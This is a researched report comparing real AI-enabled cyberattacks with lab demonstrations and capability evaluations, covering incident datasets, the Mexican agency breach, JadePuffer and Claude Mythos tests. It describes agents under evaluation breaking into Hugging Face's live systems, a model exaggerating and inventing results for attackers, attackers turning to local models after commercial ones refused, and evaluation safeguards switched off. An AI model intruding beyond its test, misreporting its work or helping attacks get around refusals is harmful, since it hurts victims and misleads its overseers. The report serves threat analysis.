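# Attention to real AI-enabled security incidents and to laboratory demonstrations

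## What separates a real AI-enabled incident from a laboratory demonstration?

An AI-enabled attack is an attack on computers or people in which the attacker used an artificial intelligence (AI) system for some or all of the work. Since 2023, security firms, AI companies, governments and journalists have reported several hundred such attacks, from faked video calls to the theft of government records. Over the same period, researchers have built AI-driven malicious software without using it against anyone, and AI companies have tested how well their models can hack. Both the real attacks and the laboratory work shape how people judge the danger. One hypothesis is that the laboratory work gets more attention, and that governments and companies set their priorities accordingly.

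Testing that hypothesis requires carefully defined terms, because news stories and databases sometimes differ on whether an event was an attack or an experiment.

### How much of the attack the AI carries out

Attackers rely on AI to very different extents. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) introduced a public dataset that tracks this from published reports. By 17 November 2026, the dataset's website, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), listed 289 attacks. AI assisted a person in 197 of them, ran parts of the attack in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. These figures cover only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up.

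In January 2024, criminals targeted the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup with a deepfake video call, in which AI imitates the face or voice of a real person. The fraud is an example of assistance because people ran it and used AI to disguise themselves.

In other attacks, people and software share the technical work. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, written for the security firm Bitdefender in November 2026, Baciu described a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a victim's data and demand payment to restore it. A person carried out some parts of the operation, and an AI agent, a language model connected to tools that it can use step after step, handled others.

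The best-known case of AI running an attack alone is JadePuffer, the cloud security firm Sysdig's name for an extortion operation in the summer of 2026. Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER* that an agent entered an exposed server, collected passwords and keys, and moved on to a separate production database. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. Sysdig inferred the AI's role from traces of the attack. The attack code explained the purpose of each step, and after one failed login a working fix followed in 31 seconds, faster than a person could have diagnosed and fixed the fault.

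JadePuffer ran on its own only in the sense that no person steered the individual steps. A person had set up the infrastructure, found the first credentials and chosen the victim, as Clark explained in ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*. Some coverage left this out. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* disputed descriptions of the attack as run "without any human oversight", and the machine-written summary in OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), a database entry, describes the agent as working "without human intervention".

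*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard, with six levels of autonomy adapted from those used for self-driving cars. The top two levels cover the same four tasks: planning, scanning for weaknesses, exploiting them and mitigating them. Of these two levels, only the lower includes an existing tool, and the paper calls full autonomy "aspirational". By this standard, software can carry out every task in an attack without being autonomous.

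### Harm that occurred and harm that was plausible

How much the AI did is separate from whether anyone was harmed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, classifies AI events by harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out its definitions, which are based on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments.

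Under these definitions, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" any of these harms. Both definitions cover hacking, because intentional misuse, such as a criminal's use of a chatbot, counts as use, and financial loss counts as harm to property. A near miss, where harm could have followed but did not, is a hazard.

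The OECD applies the definitions in a public database that it builds from news reports. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that most of the sorting is automatic. Language models first label each event an incident, a hazard or unrelated, based on a summary of its news coverage. They then label each article separately, and if those labels differ, the event gets the most common one. The OECD does not independently verify the stories.

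In two entries from the OECD's monitor, the difference is whether harm has occurred. *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* reports that attackers used the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data from Mexican government agencies. The monitor lists this as an incident. Mexican authorities denied the breach, but the explanation attached to the label gives more weight to the published report and expert analysis, and treats the harm as realised. *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* describes software that a New York University team built to show what criminals might do with language models. The monitor lists it as a hazard because nobody had used the software against a victim.

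The prototype got that label by a narrow majority, since the models classified three of the five articles listed under it as describing a hazard and two as describing an incident. In one of those two, the South African broadcaster eNCA announced the "first ever AI powered ransomware", and the model's output described the software as already locking up people's data. If the models had classified one more article as describing an incident, the majority rule would have led to the university prototype being recorded as an incident.

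*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses "incident" for both near misses and events that caused real-world harm. It also notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Two totals of "AI incidents" may therefore differ only because one includes near misses.

When comparing attacks with demonstrations, whom an event reached matters more than whether it caused harm. A real incident is an AI-enabled attack or intrusion that reached actual victims or systems outside a test, whether or not it succeeded. *AI Hacking Incidents* includes a failed attempt in April 2024 to deceive the password-management company LastPass by imitating its chief executive's voice. This is a real incident because a criminal tried it on a real company, though under the OECD's definitions it would probably be a near miss and therefore a hazard. Realised harm is a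 narrower category, limited to loss or damage that has actually happened.

### Demonstrations, evaluations and tests that reach real systems

A laboratory demonstration is a prototype, experiment or staged test that shows what an AI system can do and has no intended victim, such as the New York University ransomware. A capability evaluation is a demonstration in which testers follow a set procedure and score the result, for instance by counting the stages of a simulated network attack that a model completes. The set procedure lets testers compare models, which a single prototype does not.

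A test in which an AI system reaches and affects real systems is an evaluation incident. It has the purpose of a demonstration but the consequences of an attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents took data over several days, and Hugging Face alerted the FBI, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*.

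On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. The public had no way of knowing that it was a test until the party responsible published its own account five days later. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* compares the two disclosures. Anyone compiling a list of attacks on 17 July would have recorded the intrusion as a real incident by an unknown adversary, and a week later would have had to reclassify it as a test.

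How to classify OpenAI's test, which affected Hugging Face, is open to argument. Adaptive Security, a vendor writing about three intrusions that became public within five weeks, classes the OpenAI case and a similar one at Meta as authorised tests. It distinguishes them from an outside attacker's live campaign against a Taiwan government network. That is a fair description of their purpose, but OpenAI's approval covered its own test, and Hugging Face had evidently not agreed to take part. An evaluation incident like this belongs in its own category, separate from demonstrations and attacks, because it has a victim but no attacker who meant harm.

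Conclusions drawn from such a case should also take account of the test conditions. Dubach pointed out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests and switched off the filters it uses on its public products. The models took many actions without a person approving each one, but people had chosen the goal, the tools, the computing power and the permissions. Much the same caution applies to calling JadePuffer "autonomous".

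### Four kinds of attention

News attention to any of these events is coverage, which a researcher can measure by counting articles or outlets. Public attention is the interest of ordinary people, visible in web searches and surveys. Expert attention is discussion among security professionals and researchers. Official attention is action by public bodies, such as a warning, an investigation, a hearing or a law.

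An event can rank high on one of these and low on another because the audiences look for different things. JadePuffer made a good news story as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. Defenders had less reason for excitement because none of the individual techniques was new, according to Clark's own report. On 6 July 2026, the day *Infosecurity Magazine* covered the case, the security firm Expel responded with *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026). A simple count of expert posts would include Expel's, even though its purpose was to calm people down.

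Official attention depends partly on whether a victim goes to the police and whether the government concerned accepts that an incident occurred. Authorities that deny a breach, as Mexico's did, have little reason to open a public inquiry into it, even if the press covers it widely.

Press attention can also lead to attention from policymakers. The OECD built its monitor to inform policy discussions and fills it from the news, so an attack that no outlet covers cannot reach policymakers by that route. Many attacks may get little or no coverage. Of the 289 attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents*, only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers, while 201 were reported by one and 31 are known only through an incident database. This suggests that most real attacks get little coverage, but it is weak evidence of how attention to them compares with attention to demonstrations, because the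 number of publishers doesn't measure readership and the dataset includes no demonstrations.

### Three claims to test

The hypothesis that demonstrations draw attention away from real attacks combines three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. No known study directly compares the attention that demonstrations and real attacks receive.

The most basic claim is that laboratory demonstrations get more attention than real incidents. Any comparison depends heavily on which events a researcher picks, since a famous prototype will get more attention than a routine phishing campaign, and a huge breach will get more than an obscure experiment. A fair test would compare typical demonstrations with typical attacks, and the best-known demonstrations with the best-known attacks, for one kind of attention at a time. It would also count evaluation incidents separately, because adding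 one that made headlines, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, to either group could change the result.

Even if such a gap exists, the importance of the events might explain it, contrary to the hypothesis. A demonstration can deserve more notice than an attack because it may reveal an ability that nobody had seen before, whereas the thousandth AI-written phishing email reveals very little. Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences, and by that definition a prototype can matter a great deal before it has hurt anyone. To support the hypothesis, a researcher would have to match demonstrations and attacks for severity, novelty and exposure (the number of people or systems through which the harm could occur) and still find a difference in attention.

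The last claim is that the imbalance distorts priorities, so that governments and companies put effort into dangers they have seen in tests at the expense of harm that is already happening. Establishing this would require showing that a different division of effort could have prevented more harm, which is much harder than showing a difference in the number of articles. Evidence that officials cite test results is not enough, because preparing for a plausible harm before it occurs is ordinary prudence, and Perset and Aranda defined hazards partly so that governments could track them. Test results could also skew policy with hardly any news coverage, if officials follow capability evaluations closely while newspapers ignore them.

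## What does the record of real attacks show?

Comparing the attention that real attacks and demonstrations receive requires knowing how many attacks there have been and what they did. Nobody has a complete count. Partial counts come from published reports, one AI company's records of its users, and what one security firm saw on its customers' computers. Each has different gaps.

### Reported attacks since 2023

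More than half of the 289 attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents* date from 2026, although the dataset ends on 17 November of that year. The share in which AI ran some or all of the attack, rather than helping a person, has also grown.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI ran some or all of the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026 (to 17 November) | 177 | 79 | 45% |

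Each entry is one operation that an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press has publicly described. Each has a grade for the strength of the evidence that the attacker used AI. An entry is "confirmed" when the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as usage records, recovered prompts or a recording. It is "strong" when a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces, such as code comments that look machine-written. It is "suspected" when the evidence is weaker, such as a single second-hand report or the attacker's own claim.

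Of the 289 entries, 146 are graded confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected, so counting only confirmed entries would roughly halve the total. The Arup video-call fraud is confirmed. FunkSec, a type of ransomware whose code appears to be partly AI-written, is graded strong, and a fake kidnapping in 2023 that reportedly involved a cloned voice is only suspected. The grades don't measure harm, and the failed attempt to deceive LastPass is also graded confirmed.

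Because the dataset counts published reports, part of the rise may be because more investigators are looking for AI in attacks. Disclosures about one company's product can also noticeably change a small annual total. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 are from February and concern hacking groups' use of ChatGPT, which OpenAI was best placed to see.

A general increase in reporting would not explain why AI ran a growing share of the attacks, because extra reports of ordinary scams would lower that share. The 45% figure could still be too high if investigators are more likely to publish a case when an agent ran the attack than when a criminal used a chatbot to polish an email.

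### One AI company's records of its users

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has records of what attackers ask an AI system to do, which journalists usually lack. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the 832 are only some of those that Anthropic banned. For each account, they summarised the activity and matched the techniques to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave them 13,873 observations.

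They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. Claude helped 560 of them with malware, but only 54 (6.5%) with lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Over the year, attackers' use of Claude to find user accounts inside networks they had already entered rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

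Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a smaller difference than one might expect. The company concludes that Claude can now carry out steps for people who once lacked the knowledge to attempt them.

A rise in risk scores does not necessarily mean that more attacks succeeded. Guru and colleagues designed the score to flag a user who builds working malware even if there is no known victim, and they caution that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. They also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

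Records from a single company have other limits. Anthropic cannot see attackers who use a competitor's models or run a downloadable model on their own machines, and it cannot study the users it failed to catch. Its records often end before the outcome, so they may include malicious code that Claude wrote but not whether anyone used it. An account also doesn't always correspond to one attack, since a person can open several accounts and some users may never have attacked anyone. The 56% therefore describes a selected group of Claude users, not attackers in general.

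### Malicious files on customers' computers

Security firms can detect an attack when malicious software arrives on a customer's computer. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, collected 405 malware files for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) from the company's own analysis service, the malware-sharing site VirusTotal and published research. The team included any file connected to AI, even cryptocurrency-mining software that merely had "ChatGPT" in its name. It then searched customers' computers for the files and found 12 of the 405, or 3%.

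The largest remaining group was proof-of-concept code, which researchers write to show that a technique works. Some of this code targeted only the machine it ran on, and some of the ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address that nobody can withdraw money from. Other files came from organisations testing their own defences, or were ordinary malware with AI branding. Most of the AI malware that Unit 42 could collect was therefore closer to a laboratory demonstration than to a real incident.

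Seven of the 12 files found at Palo Alto Networks customers were versions of FunkSec, all built within six days in January 2025. The most widespread file was a fake recipe application, which appeared at more than 50 organisations. The company reports that its products blocked all 12 files using the same methods that stop conventional malware.

Unit 42 published the 3% figure in August 2026, but its search of customers' computers covered December 2024 to June 2025, before Anthropic detected its espionage case and before the Mexican breaches. The team also searched by hash, a fingerprint of a file that changes if the file is altered even slightly. Such a search would mostly miss an attacker who uses AI to produce a new version of a file every day. It would also mostly miss an attacker whose AI agent operates ordinary hacking tools, because no AI-related file has to reach the victim.

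Miessler has found a similar gap between the tools that exist and the tools attackers use. A second dataset, the Offsec Harness Index, lists 154 open-source "harnesses", programs that let a language model operate hacking tools. Fourteen of them had been seen in real attacks by 26 groups as of 18 November 2026, and seven had been linked to confirmed breaches.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

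Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unknown attacker, or possibly a small group, used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into Mexican federal and state agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, discovered the operation while testing new ways to observe hackers online. According to *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, Gambit's researchers found publicly available evidence of recent attacks, including long conversations with Claude about the Mexican systems. Gambit announced its findings in late February and published a technical report on 10 April.

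The alleged victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, the state governments of Jalisco, Michoacán and Tamaulipas, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. Gambit first put the theft at 150 gigabytes. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives a breakdown from the technical report:

- 195 million identities and tax records
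- 15.5 million vehicle records, with licence plates, names and addresses
- 3.6 million records of property owners
- 2.28 million other property records
- records of births, deaths and marriages

The tax figure is larger than Mexico's population of roughly 130 million, so it cannot be a count of living residents. Gambit believed the attacker wanted government identities, but in February it was unclear what, if anything, the attacker had done with them. The researchers did not think a foreign government was behind the operation.

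The attacker wrote more than 1,000 prompts, which led to over 5,000 commands. Gambit attributed about three-quarters of the remote hacking activity to Claude, which looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and worked out how to automate the theft. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 handled much of the analysis. A program sent it data from 305 internal servers, and the model turned the data into 2,597 reports, which the attacker then gave to Claude. SOCRadar, another security firm, identifies the servers as the tax authority's. Claude refused some requests and questioned whether the work was legitimate, but complied with many others.

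Gambit also asked Dragos, a firm that specialises in industrial security, to examine the attack on the Monterrey utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. After the attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026, Claude identified a server that connected this network to the systems for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment. The attacker had shown no interest in such systems until then. Claude rated the server a valuable target and tried a long list of passwords, none of which worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

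Mexican authorities dispute much of Gambit's account. The tax authority said it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach, and the electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco's government also denied a breach, saying the attack had affected only federal networks, which is hard to reconcile with the two federal denials. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) adds that officials had announced an investigation in December into breaches at various public institutions, though it was unclear whether these were connected to the Claude case.

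Despite the denials, there is strong evidence that someone used AI in an attack on Mexican agencies. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, OpenAI confirmed that the attacker had tried to misuse its models, and Dragos analysed attack files itself. OpenAI said its tools refused to comply, but Gambit and Dragos both describe GPT models processing the collected data.

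The size of the theft is less certain. The published totals come from Gambit, which worked from material the attacker had left exposed, and the two AI companies did not address them in their statements. Independent confirmation would probably have to come from the agencies, but those that have commented in detail deny that a breach took place.

### Espionage, emergency services and online stores

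In November 2025, three months before the Mexican case became public, Anthropic disclosed an operation in which AI did an even larger share of the work. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

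The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as the move from scouting a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, preparing an attack and carrying it out, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval.

Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its claims.

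All of this comes from Anthropic's own investigation. In its report, Anthropic named no victims and included none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other firms could have used to look for the same group. Guru and colleagues later gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, although it had used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users had each used. They thought the group stood out because it had built a system in which Claude could carry out one stage of an attack after another.

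A year later, a lone operator in Taiwan ran a campaign of comparable ambition. *BOSSAI*, published by the security firm Acronis on 4 November 2026, reports that the operator used 12 AI agents to target hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The targets included banks, universities, military systems and government emergency services. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency-service providers, and the theft of medical and other personal data.

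Acronis had an unusually complete view of the operator's system, including its failures. The system had hundreds of targets but did not breach all of them. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to take part in the attacks. The operator turned to weaker models running on local machines, which made frequent mistakes and produced more information than one person could handle. The agents had instructions not to bother the operator, and they passed over a Honduran military base because they judged it outside their assignment.

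The wave of October 2026 included a cheaper and more indiscriminate campaign. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reports that a researcher watched for a couple of weeks as a Chinese-speaking hacker broke into the websites of more than 100 companies. *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026) names the researcher as Snorre Fagerland of NorForge, a Norwegian-led security company. The campaign began on 25 September and mainly targeted online stores in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan.

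The agents tried more than 1,200 websites and got into roughly one in twelve. Victims included the farm-equipment maker Deere, the engine manufacturer Cummins and the appliance company SharkNinja. Forlini (2026) reported in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the hacker spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek models and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That comes to about $50 for each successful breach. The intrusions are well documented, but Reuters could not determine whether they led to data theft, as EconoTimes noted in *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026).

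The same month, an attacker used an autonomous AI model against OpenCode, an AI coding platform, and broke into the accounts of 1.4% of its users. The attacker spent users' money, and some people lost as much as $1,700.

### Faster versions of old methods, or a change in kind?

Most investigators agree that the attackers in these cases relied on familiar techniques, but they disagree about whether using them faster, more cheaply and with less skill is a new kind of threat. The date of each opinion matters because many cases came to light during 2026.

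In November 2025 Anthropic called its espionage case a "fundamental shift" in how advanced attackers use AI. It based this on the AI's degree of autonomy rather than on the group's tools, which the same report describes as overwhelmingly standard and open-source. The company argued that AI could now do the work of whole teams of experienced hackers, which would let groups with less money and expertise carry out large attacks.

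Dragos took a more cautious view in May 2026. It found nothing new in the techniques used against the Monterrey utility and thought some public discussion of autonomous attacks on infrastructure was hype. AI mattered because it was fast. Claude identified the link to industrial equipment within hours, and a basic system for controlling compromised computers became a polished one within two days. According to Dragos, defenders therefore have less time between a break-in and an attempt on industrial systems.

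Also in May, Google reported a case that fits the "old methods" view less well. According to OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026), a criminal group had used AI to find and exploit a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. It was the first known case of its kind. The flaw was in a widely used system administration tool, and Google stopped the group before a planned mass attack. Human hackers also find zero-days, so the type of attack was not new, but the AI had apparently done more than speed up the use of published methods. The evidence included explanatory comments and coding patterns typical of AI, which suggest that AI wrote the code but are not a direct record of it doing so.

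Palo Alto Networks took a view closer to Dragos's in August. It concluded that AI changes how people write malware but not how the malware behaves once it runs, so existing defences still work. That conclusion concerns malicious files, and the underlying data from customers' computers ended in June 2025. It has little bearing on agents that break in with stolen passwords and ordinary tools.

By October, experts were emphasizing cost more. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told Forlini that agents working at a fraction of the cost of human attackers fundamentally change "the economics of exploitation". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that autonomous attacks were becoming more common, mainly because the tools had improved over the past year or so.

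Judgements from the first half of 2026 that autonomous attacks were rare no longer hold in general. JadePuffer, the extortion operation that an agent carried out, came to light that summer, and the campaign against online stores followed in the autumn. Neither attacked industrial control systems, so neither contradicts what Dragos said about them. On this evidence, the cautious view still holds for those systems but looks much weaker for exposed servers and poorly protected websites.

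The cost argument needs better evidence than the $50 figure. That sum covers only the use of AI models, not the hacker's time or other expenses. Criminals could also scan thousands of websites cheaply long before language models existed. Conventional scanners mostly repeat fixed tests, though, while an agent can adapt to what it finds. To show how much AI has changed the economics, researchers would need to know how many of the same 1,200 sites an ordinary automated attack would have breached, and at what price.

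## What can a laboratory demonstration establish about attacks outside the laboratory?

Laboratory testers can run several AI models against the same target, under the same conditions, as often as they like. Investigators of real attacks usually cannot make such comparisons. For example, nobody can rerun the campaign against online stores with a different model, or with none, to see how many sites the hacker would still have breached. But testers have to simplify the target to make these comparisons, and the value of a result depends largely on what they leave out.

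### Four kinds of test, from written questions to real software

In the simplest tests, testers ask a model written questions, then compare the answers with a key or check whether any code in them runs. This measures what the model knows and how often it refuses, but not whether anyone could turn its answers into a working attack.

Hacking puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges require the model to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". Cybench, one widely used set, contains 40 such puzzles from four competitions. These puzzles mostly test one skill at a time, and their designers make sure that a solution exists. Nobody is defending the system, so the model loses no points for using methods that a defender would easily notice.

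Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, are closer to a real intrusion because the model has to combine many steps across several computers. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, arranges the weaknesses in its ranges into a chain and records how far a model gets. The chain begins after the attacker has gained access to the network. The institute's early ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts.

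The most realistic tests search real software for flaws that nobody knew about. A model cannot have memorised an unpublished flaw, so finding one is good evidence of ability, and testers can add up what the search cost. But the tests use an isolated copy of the software, so they leave out finding an organisation that runs it, getting past its defences and making money once inside. Many attackers don't need new flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that much real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but that some users have not yet patched.

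All four kinds of test also leave out the attacker's aims. Testers choose the target and tell the model what to achieve, whereas a criminal has to decide whether the same target is worth the money and the risk.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusually strong hacking skills. The company gave access only to selected partners, so they could secure important software before other developers released similar models.

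Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had developed 181 working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for the part of the Firefox 147 web browser that runs code from websites. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had developed only two in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic explained the set-up in the model's system card, a technical document about its abilities and risks. Testers gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox and ran five trials on each group, or 250 in all. To succeed, the model had to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which a website's code should never be able to do. The model succeeded in 181 trials (72%) and gained partial control in another 29.

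In the trials behind that 72%, the testers supplied the flaws, which Mozilla had fixed in the next version of Firefox. They also removed defences, including the sandbox, which keeps a website's code away from the rest of the computer. The figure is therefore not the chance of breaking into an ordinary, updated browser. Almost every successful trial relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, full success fell to 4.4% of trials, according to *Firefox 147*, a web page that reads the figures off the system card's charts. The model still gained at least partial control in 85.2%.

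In separate work, Mythos Preview did get past a browser's defences by combining four flaws into one exploit that escaped two sandboxes. Carlini and colleagues presented this as a single case and gave no success rate.

The search for unknown flaws was less artificial. Testers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a short instruction to find a security flaw. The model ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one, and separate copies then examined the highest-ranked files. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

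One search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues caution that the lower figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

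Anthropic said the model had found thousands of other serious flaws. At the time, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so the company withheld most of the details. It published digital fingerprints of some documents, which would let outsiders confirm later that the documents had existed in April.

Human experts had reviewed 198 of the reports and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model. However, Anthropic sent the most severe findings to reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not typical of the rest. A serious flaw also doesn't always lead to an attack. Mythos Preview found one in software that cloud companies use to keep customers' systems apart, but could not build a working exploit for it.

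Outside evidence supports some of Anthropic's claims more strongly than others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking tests in its review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these tests measured the ability to exploit flaws rather than find them.

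The review expressed less confidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the rise may partly reflect much more searching. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched curl's code, which suggests they had found most of the flaws Mythos Preview could find.

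The AI Security Institute ran its own tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

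The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once given access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

### How far later models have gone

These figures were soon out of date. By the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten. That version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that no model had completed before, in three of ten runs.

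Epoch AI's account suggests that AISI's first results for Claude Mythos came from a weaker, earlier version than the one Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. For about a month, the best-known independent test therefore understated the capabilities of the model already in use. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that Mythos appeared to have gained new capabilities, but on Epoch AI's account the newer tests used the version that partners already had.

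*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two later, harder tests led by university researchers. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the engine that runs website code in Google's Chrome, with the engine's own sandbox switched on. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine through 21 of them. ExploitGym has 898 flaws from a wider range of software, and its main setting turns such defences off. In that setting, the model exploited 157 of the flaws within a two-hour limit.

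These scores don't show that defences made the task easier, because the tests differ in how many of their flaws can be exploited. Epoch AI notes that ExploitBench includes only flaws that experts know or strongly suspect to be exploitable, while ExploitGym estimates that 60 to 70% of its flaws are. A percentage from one test is a poor guide to results on another unless the tasks are similar.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

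The most recent result came on 1 December, when the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in, so the models had to find routes that the designers had not intended. This removes one of the main objections to the April results. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a member of the public would not necessarily get the same results with them.

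### Why a test can overstate or understate the danger

A test can make an attack look easier than it is by switching off the model's safeguards, as the refusals that hampered the lone operator in Taiwan suggest, or by leaving out defenders. In a real company, a clumsy step might alert someone who cuts off the attacker's access, while in most of the ranges described here the model can try again.

A model can also score well without showing the skill the testers meant to measure. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of those attempts used the intended flaw. The other 69 still count as hacking, because they involved running code without permission, but they don't show that the model could exploit the intended flaw. In a few trials on known Linux flaws, the model referred to published instructions for exploiting them, so it may have relied partly on memory.

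Other features of a test lower the result. The AI Security Institute limited each attempt at The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit, so the institute's testers expected it to score higher with more tokens. A well-funded attacker could pay for more tokens and could also step in whenever the model got stuck.

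A test can't measure further progress once models reach its maximum score. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench puzzles that Anthropic ran, in each of ten trials, so no later model can beat its score. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that the institute was already warning in the spring that the latest models were becoming too capable for its tests. The institute tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human. In February, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models then beat that trend.

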